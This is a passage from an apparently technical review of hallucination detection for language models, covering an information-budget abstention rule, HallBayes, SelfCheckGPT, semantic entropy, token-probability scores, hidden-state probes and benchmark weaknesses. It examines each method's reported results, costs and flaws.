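
It is zero when a and b are equal and grows as b moves away from a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The rule combines three quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
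| Information budget | Average of KL(r, q_k) over the orders | Distance from the model's probabilities to the verifier's |
| Bits-to-Trust | KL(1 − h, lowest q_k) | Distance from the model's lowest probability to the target |
| Information Sufficiency Ratio | Budget / Bits-to-Trust | Answer if it is at least 1, otherwise abstain or find more evidence |

Chlon and colleagues give an example with a target error rate of 5%, so the target reliability is 0.95. If the lowest probability is 0.10, Bits-to-Trust is

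0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) = 1.994 nats

With a budget of 2.0 nats, the ratio is just over 1, so the system answers. If the lowest probability is 0.02, Bits-to-Trust rises to 3.519 nats. The same budget then gives a ratio of 0.57, so the system abstains.

The rule is based on an inequality. If the verifier gives an outcome probability p, and the model gives it an average probability of q over the orders, then the budget is at least KL(p, q). The proof uses the known facts that averaging the model's distributions over the orders can't increase the average divergence from the verifier's distribution, and that grouping all possible answers into "right" and "wrong" can't increase it either.

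This inequality gives the minimum budget that a given reliability requires. It doesn't guarantee that a system with that budget will be that reliable, which is what a user of the rule needs. The paper's Risk-of-Hallucination has the same problem. Chlon and colleagues compute it by subtracting from 1 the highest reliability that the inequality allows for a given budget. With an average probability of 0.10, for example, a budget of 1 nat allows a reliability of at most 68.9%, which gives a risk of 31.1%. But that is the lowest error rate the budget allows, and the real one could be higher.

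### What did the audit measure?

Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 held-out items, presenting the evidence for each in six different orders. They set the threshold to 1 in advance and used a single model, Gemma-2-9B, which they had fine-tuned on four of the five benchmarks in the test. The system abstained on 24.1% of the items. They reported a 95% interval of 0.0 to 0.7% for the hallucination rate, and an accuracy of 80.5% on the items the system attempted.

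The system hardly ever hallucinated, but its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was 19.5%, or about 78 of roughly 400. Chlon and colleagues score hallucination and accuracy separately and note that the two need not agree. "Hallucination" means failing the yes-or-no test that the rule uses, and "accuracy" means getting the task right.

A more basic problem is that the audit computed the budget from the correct label. The verifier's probability r was 1 for the correct outcome, so the budget was KL(1, q) = −ln q, where q is the model's probability for that outcome. The budget therefore grows as the model becomes less likely to be right.

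Suppose the model gives the correct outcome the same probability q under every order. The budget is then the distance from q to certainty, while Bits-to-Trust is the distance from q to 95%. For any q up to 95%, certainty is further away, so the ratio is always above 1 and the rule always answers. The one exception comes from a technical limit, since the audit clipped each term of the budget at 6 nats to keep extreme values from dominating. With a 5% target, the rule then gives:

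| Probability of the correct outcome, under every order | Budget | Bits-to-Trust | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.40 | Answer |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | Answer |
| 2% | 3.91 | 3.52 | 1.11 | Answer |
| 0.1% | 6.00 (clipped from 6.91) | 6.36 | 0.94 | Abstain |

In the third row, the model would make the wrong decision 98% of the time, and the rule would not abstain. When the probability of the correct outcome is about the same in every order of the evidence, the rule abstains only if that probability is below about 0.15%. When it varies between orders, the rule can abstain at higher probabilities, because one low probability raises Bits-to-Trust more than it raises the average budget. The rule therefore mostly tests whether the model's decision depends on the order of the evidence. Such consistency may well be a useful signal, but a model can also make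 the same wrong decision in every order.

A table in an appendix lists a case in which the correct outcome has an average probability of 0.000 and the budget is 0.83 nats, but the audit's formula would give almost 6. In the rest of the table, the budget rises with the probability, whereas −ln q falls. The table and the audit must define the budget differently, so it's unclear what an engineer should compute to reproduce the result.

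In another experiment, Chlon and colleagues kept the prompt at four pieces of evidence and randomly varied how many supported the answer. Going from none to three cut hallucination by 17.6 percentage points and raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 points. This is a good reason to think relevant evidence helps, but it doesn't support the rule. Under the rule, the budget must be large enough to justify answering, yet each supporting piece lowered the measured budget by 0.375 nats.

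The findings on the order of evidence are better supported. On 3,059 items, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both gave different probabilities when the same evidence came in a different order, and the differences grew with the number of pieces of evidence. An engineer with a small model could shuffle the documents a few times and average the probabilities, which takes one short run per order. There is less to gain with larger models, because the differences grew less than a tenth as steeply for Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

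Chlon and colleagues say their rule requires a verifier and does not cover open-ended text without one. If the verifier is itself a language model, someone has to measure how reliable it is. They describe their result as a single audit of one fine-tuned model and do not claim that the threshold works for every model family.

The rule is much less useful as a forecast because it needs a verifier. In two of the paper's three proposed uses, a database or tool supplies the correct decision before the model answers, so the software could just return that decision. In the third, the model drafts something, such as code, and the verifier then tests it. This can be very useful, but it checks a draft rather than predicting the risk before the model answers.

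### The HallBayes toolkit

Leon Chlon's research group, Hassana Labs, had already released a toolkit called HallBayes in 2025. It uses the same terms but works differently and needs no verifier. According to SourcePulse's *hallbayes*, a summary of the toolkit on a software directory, HallBayes makes several weakened copies of the user's prompt by leaving out some of the evidence or, if the prompt contains none, by masking names, numbers and titles. It then compares how likely the model is to answer the full prompt and the weakened copies. If the model would answer the full prompt but refuse most of the copies, the missing details must have mattered, and the toolkit counts this as a large information budget.

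A model's willingness to answer is a poor proxy for correctness. If a question asks for the birthday of a little-known scientist and the name is masked, almost any model will refuse, because the question no longer identifies anyone. Once the name is restored, a model that knows the birthday will answer, but so will a model prone to guessing, and HallBayes gives both a large budget. The open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested tended to answer even some unanswerable questions, and HallBayes has no obvious way to catch such cases.

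The company deepset built the calculator into an experimental version of Haystack, its framework for AI applications. A notebook, deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator*, shows what it returned for GPT-4o on questions about the Nobel Prize in Physics:

| Question | Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4o's response | Risk bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won in 2019? | None | Correct | 0.000 | Answer |
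| Who won in 2019? | Press release naming the 2019 winners | Correct | 0.541 | Answer |
| Who won in 2022? | The same 2019 press release | Declined | 1.000 | Refuse |

The toolkit assigns a risk of zero to the answer from memory and 54% to the same answer when the prompt includes the winners' names, the opposite of what an engineer would expect. It releases the second answer anyway because its decision depends on the ratio, which is 6.3, and not on the risk bound. In the third case, GPT-4o had already declined to answer on its own, so the score added nothing.

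The strange risk bound of 0.541 seems to come from safeguards in the code. The budget in that case is exactly 12 nats, which looks like a cap. With that budget, the inequality gives a risk of 0.541 if the model's average probability of answering the weakened prompts is about one in a trillion, which looks like a stand-in for zero. But the Bits-to-Trust in the same output, 1.8947 nats, corresponds to a lowest probability of 1 in 9 with a 5% target. The lowest of several probabilities can't be higher than their average, so the decision and the risk bound must use different estimates of these probabilities.

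According to SourcePulse, the toolkit may also refuse arithmetic questions, because a model can still recognise the type of question with the numbers masked, which makes the budget small. SourcePulse also warns about results when the lowest probability falls to zero. deepset has since archived the experimental package and never moved the calculator into the main version of Haystack.

Soon after the release, a commenter in a Hacker News thread of September 9, 2025, *Hallucination Risk Calculator* (2025), objected that neither the code nor the paper behind it showed that the scores predict hallucinations. The 2026 paper partly answers this objection. It reports a held-out test with a threshold fixed in advance, and it was reviewed at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. But it tests shuffled evidence with a known correct label, not masked prompts or the willingness to answer. It also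 gives no AUROC and no comparison with a simpler predictor on the same items, so it still does not show that HallBayes's own scores predict hallucinations.

Hassana Labs has since moved on to checking what models write. Its website, *When AI fails, and why*, presents a tool called Berry as its verifier for AI answers, and leochlon's *hallbayes*, the repository that used to hold the calculator, now describes Berry instead. Berry needs the probabilities of individual tokens, so it doesn't work with models whose providers don't return them, including Anthropic's.

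A team that still wants to try HallBayes, or any similar predictor, can run the missing test itself by grading the model's answers to a few hundred of the product's own questions and computing the AUROC of the risk scores. The AUROC of question length is a useful baseline, because length is trivial to measure and any useful predictor should beat it easily.

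## What do the model's own signals reveal about an answer?

After a model answers a question, software can sample more answers and check whether they agree, or read the probabilities and hidden states the model computed while generating the answer. Neither method needs a search engine or a reference document. But these signals only measure how consistently or readily the model produces a statement, and a model can produce a false statement very consistently.

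### Agreement between sampled answers

A model should name the same birthplace every time it writes about a person if its training text mentioned that town often, but if it has to guess, the towns will probably differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this idea to score each sentence of an answer from the model's text output alone. After generating the answer, the program generates 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1, which means it draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. It then compares each sentence of the answer with each of the 20 responses.

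The best of the five comparison methods they tried was to ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75. The second-best method used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its score is the average probability of contradiction. The two methods can differ on details that rarely come up in the samples. If only the original answer mentions a prize, the first method gives that sentence a high score because no sample supports it, even if the prize is real, while the NLI model may find no contradiction and give it a low score.

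The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the percentage of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over all possible thresholds. Flagging sentences at random would score 73.0. The best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities was 87.5, and asking a language model to compare the samples scored 93.4. When they averaged the sentence scores for each passage, the comparison method's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, against 0.58 for token probabilities.

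Errors are easy to detect in a model that gets three sentences in four wrong, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The findings on how much computation the method needs probably apply better. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. The passages averaged eight sentences, so using 20 samples means generating 20 extra passages and making about 160 yes-or-no calls, while using 4 means generating 4 passages and making about 32 calls. The NLI version replaces those calls with a small classifier and still reached a correlation of 0.74 with 20 samples.

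Manakul and colleagues also compared each sentence with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with samples, and the correlation rose to 0.86. When a trustworthy reference text exists, comparing the answer with it takes less computation and is more accurate than sampling.

One sentence can mix true and false details. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore checks agreement fact by fact, writing each fact as a triple such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). For very short answers, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes a simpler score, the share of extra answers that exactly match the first. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement.

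### Asking the model whether it was right

Software can also send the question and answer back to the model, or to another model, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a version in which the model chooses "incorrect", "uncertain" or "correct", scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. This takes one short call and no labelled examples.

In their tests on several question sets, scores based on agreement or token probabilities consistently beat this kind of judgement. One likely reason is that a model which has learned a wrong date will tend to accept the same date when it appears in the prompt. Also, with only three possible replies, most answers will tie at "correct", so the score can't rank them.

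### Token probabilities

Where a provider returns token probabilities, the simplest score is the average negative log-probability,

−(1/J) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_J)

where J is the number of tokens and p_j is the probability the model gave token j. It costs nothing extra, but averaging hides the place where the uncertainty occurred. Take a ten-token sentence in which nine tokens have a probability of 90% and one, the start of a surname, has 10%. The average is 0.33. A sentence whose ten tokens all have a probability of 72% gets the same 0.33, although nothing in it stands out. Taking the largest value instead of the average separates the two, at 2.30 and 0.33. In the GPT-3 test, the largest value was also better than the average at finding false sentences, scoring 87.5 against 83.2.

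A low probability can also mean only that the model could have phrased the sentence differently. This is a bigger problem in long answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and split the answers into claims. Token probability was no better than guessing at predicting which claims were correct. Neither was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens.

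Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, got better results on the same collection with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They scored only the tokens that make up names, dates, citations and similar details, and got AUROCs of 0.76 from token probabilities and 0.74 from entropy. This test and the earlier one used different methods to label errors, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but ignoring the words around a name plausibly removes much of the noise from phrasing.

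If a provider returns no probabilities, an engineer can run the text through an open model and use that model's probabilities, but this worked badly for Manakul and colleagues. With LLaMA-30B as the stand-in, the best correlation with human ratings fell from 0.58 to 0.36, and with some other open models, detection was close to random. They suggest that models have different writing styles, so a stand-in can give ordinary words a low probability just because it would have used others.

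P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), uses token probabilities differently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers, listed them in a new prompt with the model's likeliest answer, and asked the model whether that answer was (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability of the token "a", so it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The prompt also contained up to 20 solved examples, so this version needs a few labels. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that takes one extra model call per answer.

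### Log-probabilities as a time series

Averages and maximums both discard the order of the tokens. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps that order by treating the answer as a time series. For each token, the program records 20 log-probabilities, one for the chosen token and 19 for the most likely alternatives. It adds five other numbers, including the entropy among the alternatives, the rank of the chosen token, and how much the uncertainty changed since the previous token. A small recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions. The program averages the network's output over the 15% of positions where it is strongest and converts that average into a risk score. A short burst of uncertainty around an invented name can therefore raise the score of a long answer.

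Shapiro and colleagues trained the network on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on ten kinds of task, six of which were absent from the training data. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses. HALT scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a text classifier trained on the same responses and 0.43 for the best classifier given only summary statistics.

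The gap between 0.67 and 0.43 probably overstates how much token order adds. Random labels in the right proportions would score 0.51, so the classifier using summary statistics did worse than guessing. This suggests that its threshold transferred poorly to new tasks, though the statistics may still have been informative. HALT's AUROC of 0.72 is a better guide to its usefulness, and is clearly higher than the 0.56 that Shapiro and colleagues got from response length alone.

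Most of the test responses came from other models. The researchers fed each one to Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the probabilities it gave the existing tokens, whereas a product would score text that the model itself wrote. They tried this as well, on three datasets:

| Dataset | HALT | SelfCheckGPT with NLI |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short factual questions) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
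| XSUM (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.59 | 0.68 |

These AUROCs suggest that neither method is better in general. But the SelfCheckGPT figures come from a different paper, and only a controlled comparison on the same answers could show whether this is true.

A HALT detector works only for the model it was built for. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to probabilities from Qwen 2.5, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The Qwen detector scored 0.51 on Llama's probabilities, the same as guessing. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor, and the same labelled responses can be reused because the new model only has to process them.

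### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the spread of a model's sampled answers over distinct meanings. It solves the "Paris" and "It's Paris" problem by grouping the answers before it measures how much they vary. In the version by Farquhar and colleagues, the software goes through these steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Take the answers one at a time. If an answer and the first member of an existing group entail each other, given the question, put the answer in that group. If it fits no group, start a new one.
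3. Let p be the share of the answers in each group, and add up −p ln p over the groups.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so they belong in different groups. An NLI model or a suitably prompted general language model can test for entailment. Grouping ten answers takes 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

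Suppose five of the ten answers name Lyon, three name Paris and two name Nice. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

If all ten answers name Lyon, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0. If each answer names a different town, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

The original method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. Counting the answers in each group, as above, works about as well and needs only text, so semantic entropy can also be computed for models whose providers don't return probabilities.

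The ten answers that name Lyon have a semantic entropy of 0 whether or not she was born there. If much of the training text repeats a misconception, such as that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a model may learn it and give the same false answer ten times out of ten. Semantic entropy then ranks this answer among the safest. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They built the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed.

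The score is also the same whichever answer the user sees. In the example above, it is 1.03 nats for both Lyon, which half the samples support, and Nice, which only a fifth support. The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer would distinguish these cases.

Methods based on agreement cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. To see how much this matters in a product, an engineer can collect answers that people have marked wrong, sample each question ten more times, and count how often all ten samples repeat the error.

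### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models had to answer from memory in one sentence. For each question, the researchers graded one answer drawn at low temperature and computed the entropy from ten others. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

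| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe on the model's last hidden state | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore added about 0.10. The comparison with the probe is less informative because the probe was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, while later researchers have used thousands. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller in today's much larger models.

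Some of the remaining false alarms came from the grouping. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the exact date, so it flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a language model write several questions for each claim, with the claim as the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The method also takes far more calls, since it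 generates several questions per claim and three answers per question.

### Building a probe for finished answers

A probe avoids the repeated sampling. It works like the prompt-reading probes described earlier, except that it uses the hidden states at the answer's tokens. To build one, an engineer has the model answer a few thousand questions, uses hooks to save the hidden states as the model generates each answer, and labels each answer true or false.

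The next choices are which layer and which token to probe. The usual method is to train a probe on every layer and keep the one with the best AUROC on held-out questions. The answer's last token is a common choice because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Another option is to average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used the last token and found that layers 13 to 18 of 32 generally worked best in Llama and Mistral models. The whole experiment ran on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

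The classifier itself is a logistic regression,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that makes 4,097 parameters. Computing the risk takes a single dot product, which adds no noticeable delay.

Probes have to be trained on errors like the ones they will be used to detect. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find unfaithful statements in three tasks where the model works from a source. The probes were reliable on the task they were trained on but generalized poorly to the others. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into the text also did poorly on errors the model had made itself, so inserting errors by hand is a risky substitute for labelling the model's own.

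Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a classifier without truth labels. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled the question "high" or "low". They chose the cut-off that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of a single answer, so all the sampling happens before deployment. They also trained a version that uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

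On question sets not used in training, probes trained on semantic entropy predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness. They were less accurate than full semantic entropy, which needs five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Both methods miss misconceptions that the model always repeats, because consistent answers have low entropy.

### Flagging invented names during generation

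The probe by Obeso and colleagues estimates the hallucination risk of each token as the model writes it, so an application can highlight a possibly fabricated court case before the paragraph is finished. A single score for a long answer wouldn't show which part is wrong. The probe targets entities, such as people, organizations, places, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear first and last token, while a claim may not be clear until the sentence ends.

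To get labels, the researchers wrote more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers on general topics, famous people, scientific literature and court cases. After the target model answered, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one, and marked it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels counted as hallucinated.

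To check these labels, they had a human annotator work independently, using web search. The annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels, but with so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. They also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the final "02". Obeso and colleagues therefore scored each entity by its riskiest token. Training starts by scoring individual tokens and gradually shifts to these entity scores. By the end, it requires low scores on every token of a real name but only one high score in an invented name.

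They built two versions. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged. The other version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers, which can learn to bring out information that the probe needs. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
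| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no medical prompts from HealthBench and no mathematics, so the probes work beyond the topics they were trained on. Their advantage over scores that need less compute was smaller for short answers from a smaller model. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy reached 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92.

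The gap between the probe's 0.90 and semantic entropy's 0.71 on LongFact may be somewhat too large, because the same procedure labelled both the training and test data. If that procedure tends to mark obscure but real people as hallucinated because a web search finds little about them, the probe can learn the same error and score higher for repeating it. Semantic entropy isn't trained on labels, so it doesn't get this advantage.

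Even at 0.90, the probe makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, it caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In a text with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, that means about 14 correct flags and 8 false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as any token's risk passed a threshold. Getting a meaningful drop in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for production use.

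The adapters can also alter what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalizing changes in the model's token probabilities during training. With a strong penalty, the version for Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge model chose its answers over the original model's 52.8% of the time, so quality had not noticeably declined.

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but they made poor training data for this purpose. Probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. In the other direction, the loss was under 0.05. Teams can reuse labels across models, however. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when it learned from Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as from its own, and the researchers have published their datasets. (Developers can also use a probe's score as a reward in fine-tuning.)

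In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), Han, Band and colleagues similarly found that probes reading the hidden states of a single long answer performed comparably to methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

### Observer models for closed generators

If the answer comes from a closed model, an engineer can run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that the AUROC of their probes usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text written by a different model. This is surprising because token probabilities from a stand-in model worked so badly, and it suggests that hidden states depend less than token probabilities on a particular model's writing style.

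Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, designed a probe specifically to detect unfaithful statements in answers based on retrieved documents. An open model, which they call the observer, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass without generating any text. They average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer, leaving out the documents' tokens because these are the same whether or not the answer is faithful. They then reduce the average to 512 numbers, keeping the directions in which the training examples vary most, and apply a logistic regression. The reduction keeps the probe from memorizing its training set. It shrank the gap between the probe's AUROC on training answers and on new ones from 0.09–0.20 to about 0.01.

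The probe was trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers from the RAGTruth dataset and tested on 2,700 others from six generators. With a 3-billion-parameter observer model, it reached an AUROC of 0.879 and took 60 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor. A 14-billion-parameter observer did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.894, and took 198 milliseconds.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same observers directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, and used the probability of "yes" as the score, which gave AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.73. Both methods used the same model and a single pass, so the hidden states must contain information about unsupported statements that is missing from the yes-or-no reply. Much larger models would probably give better replies, but each check would cost more.

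Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC on its answers by about 0.02. This is encouraging for teams that switch models often, but the dataset dates from 2024 and contains no answers from current models. The default threshold needs adjusting when hallucinations are rare. At that threshold, the F1 score was about 0.40 for the two generators that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, compared with about 0.75 over all six. Because the probe learned to compare answers with documents, its results don't show whether it would catch factual errors in closed-book answers.

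### Costs and software

The methods differ mainly in whether the expense comes before deployment, as labels, or afterwards, as extra calls for every answer:

| Method | Access | Extra work per answer | Labels for training | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 4 to 20 more answers, and a check of each sentence against each one | None | One more answer if the samples run in parallel, then the checks |
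| Asking the model | Text | One short call | None | One short call |
| Average or largest log-probability | Token probabilities | None | None | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call, plus ten answers in the full version | Up to 20 examples in the prompt | One or two calls in sequence |
| HALT | 20 log-probabilities per token | A small network | About 60,000 responses | Very little |
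| Semantic entropy | Text | Ten answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks | None | One more answer if the samples run in parallel, then the checks |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | One dot product | None for truth, but ten sampled answers per training question | Almost none |
| Entity probe | Hidden states | One dot product per token | 2,000 to 25,000 annotated answers | Almost none |
| Observer probe | Text, plus an open second model | One pass through that model | About 15,000 answers | 60 to 200 milliseconds |

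Every method also needs some graded answers to set the threshold at which the software acts.

UQLM, a Python package from CVS Health, implements most of the methods that don't use hidden states. Its `BlackBoxUQ` class samples extra answers and computes semantic entropy, exact matches and NLI scores. `WhiteBoxUQ` computes average and minimum token probabilities, P(True) and the probability-based version of semantic entropy. `LLMPanel` asks one or more models to judge the answer. Each class can generate and score answers in one call, and the package works with the hosted and local models that the LangChain framework supports.

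All UQLM scores run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. For semantic entropy, the package divides the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1. The split of 5, 3 and 2 above scores 1 − 1.03/2.30, or 0.55, and ten matching answers score 1. These scores aren't calibrated probabilities, though they look like them.

A fourth class, `UQEnsemble`, takes a weighted average of several scores and can fit the weights to graded answers. In tests by Bouchard and Chauhan, the ranking of the individual scores changed considerably between datasets, and the fitted average usually beat all of its components.

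LM-Polygraph, an older package from 2023, also implements many of these scores, including semantic entropy and P(True). It builds on the Hugging Face libraries, so it suits teams that run open models themselves.

For probes, engineers have to rely on the researchers' own code. Rathmayr and colleagues have released their trained observer probes as files of 4 to 11 megabytes. The observer has to run at the same 16-bit precision as in training. When the researchers accidentally used a different precision during development, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

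## Do the detectors' reported scores hold up?

Many of the detectors described so far scored 0.85 or higher in their developers' own tests. These scores depend as much on the test answers as on the detector, and many tests use answers that the model under test did not write.

### Ready-made answers

An easy way to build a test for detectors is to collect questions with known answers and have a model such as ChatGPT write a false answer to each one, so that nobody has to check which answers are false. HaluEval, a popular dataset, was built this way. But if the true answers are short phrases from a reference and the false ones are full sentences by ChatGPT, a detector can separate them by style alone. In a product, the same model writes both the true and the false answers, so a detector can't use this difference in style.

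Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much this matters. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a handful of them on 11 other open models. Four of their six datasets, HaluEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedHallu (medicine) and a set of legal questions, supply the answers, and they say the prompt contains both a true and a false answer. They class the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated, meaning that a model wrote the answers and someone labelled them afterwards.

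Their control was a baseline that only compares the words in two texts, giving rare words more weight. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They also tested their own probe, DRIFT, which applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

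The fall in DRIFT's score is better evidence than the baseline's 0.98. The paper defines the baseline as

similarity(false answer, reference answer)

which gives one number per question and so can't rank a question's true answer against its false one. Perhaps the code compares each answer with the reference instead. In that case a true answer that is itself the reference matches perfectly, and the baseline scores close to 1 even if the wording contains no clue. It would be using the answer key, which no detector in a product has. A fairer control would be a text classifier that learns from the answers alone and then faces new questions.

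The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 doesn't depend on the baseline, but it has two possible causes. The difference in style disappears, and the errors become the model's own, which may be harder to detect than those ChatGPT made up. Whichever matters more, a high score on supplied answers is weak evidence that a detector will work on a model's own answers.

### Inconsistencies in PARALLAX

On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged about 0.88 over the twelve models. This version of SAPLMA is logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer. SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers, scored 0.54. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read hidden states.

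Several of the paper's numbers conflict with each other:

| Result | In one place | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Text baseline on HaluBench | About 0.50 | 0.77 |

The 0.78 on RAGTruth comes from a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If that figure is right, the dataset is not unsolved, though the method needs ten extra answers each time. The 0.39 comes from PRISM, a probe that adds a prompt about truthfulness before it reads the hidden states. Some of the other conflicts may come from differences in set-up that the paper doesn't explain.

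The last row matters most, because the case for the two good probes depends on HaluBench being free of wording clues. A text baseline scores 0.77 on it, which suggests that it isn't. One of the paper's methods is described as working only with supplied answers, yet it has a HaluBench score of 0.97. When DRIFT was trained on HaluEval, its best score on another dataset was 0.73, on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present that result as transfer between datasets of the same kind, although they had put the two in different groups. The probes' 0.91 may therefore also be partly due to wording.

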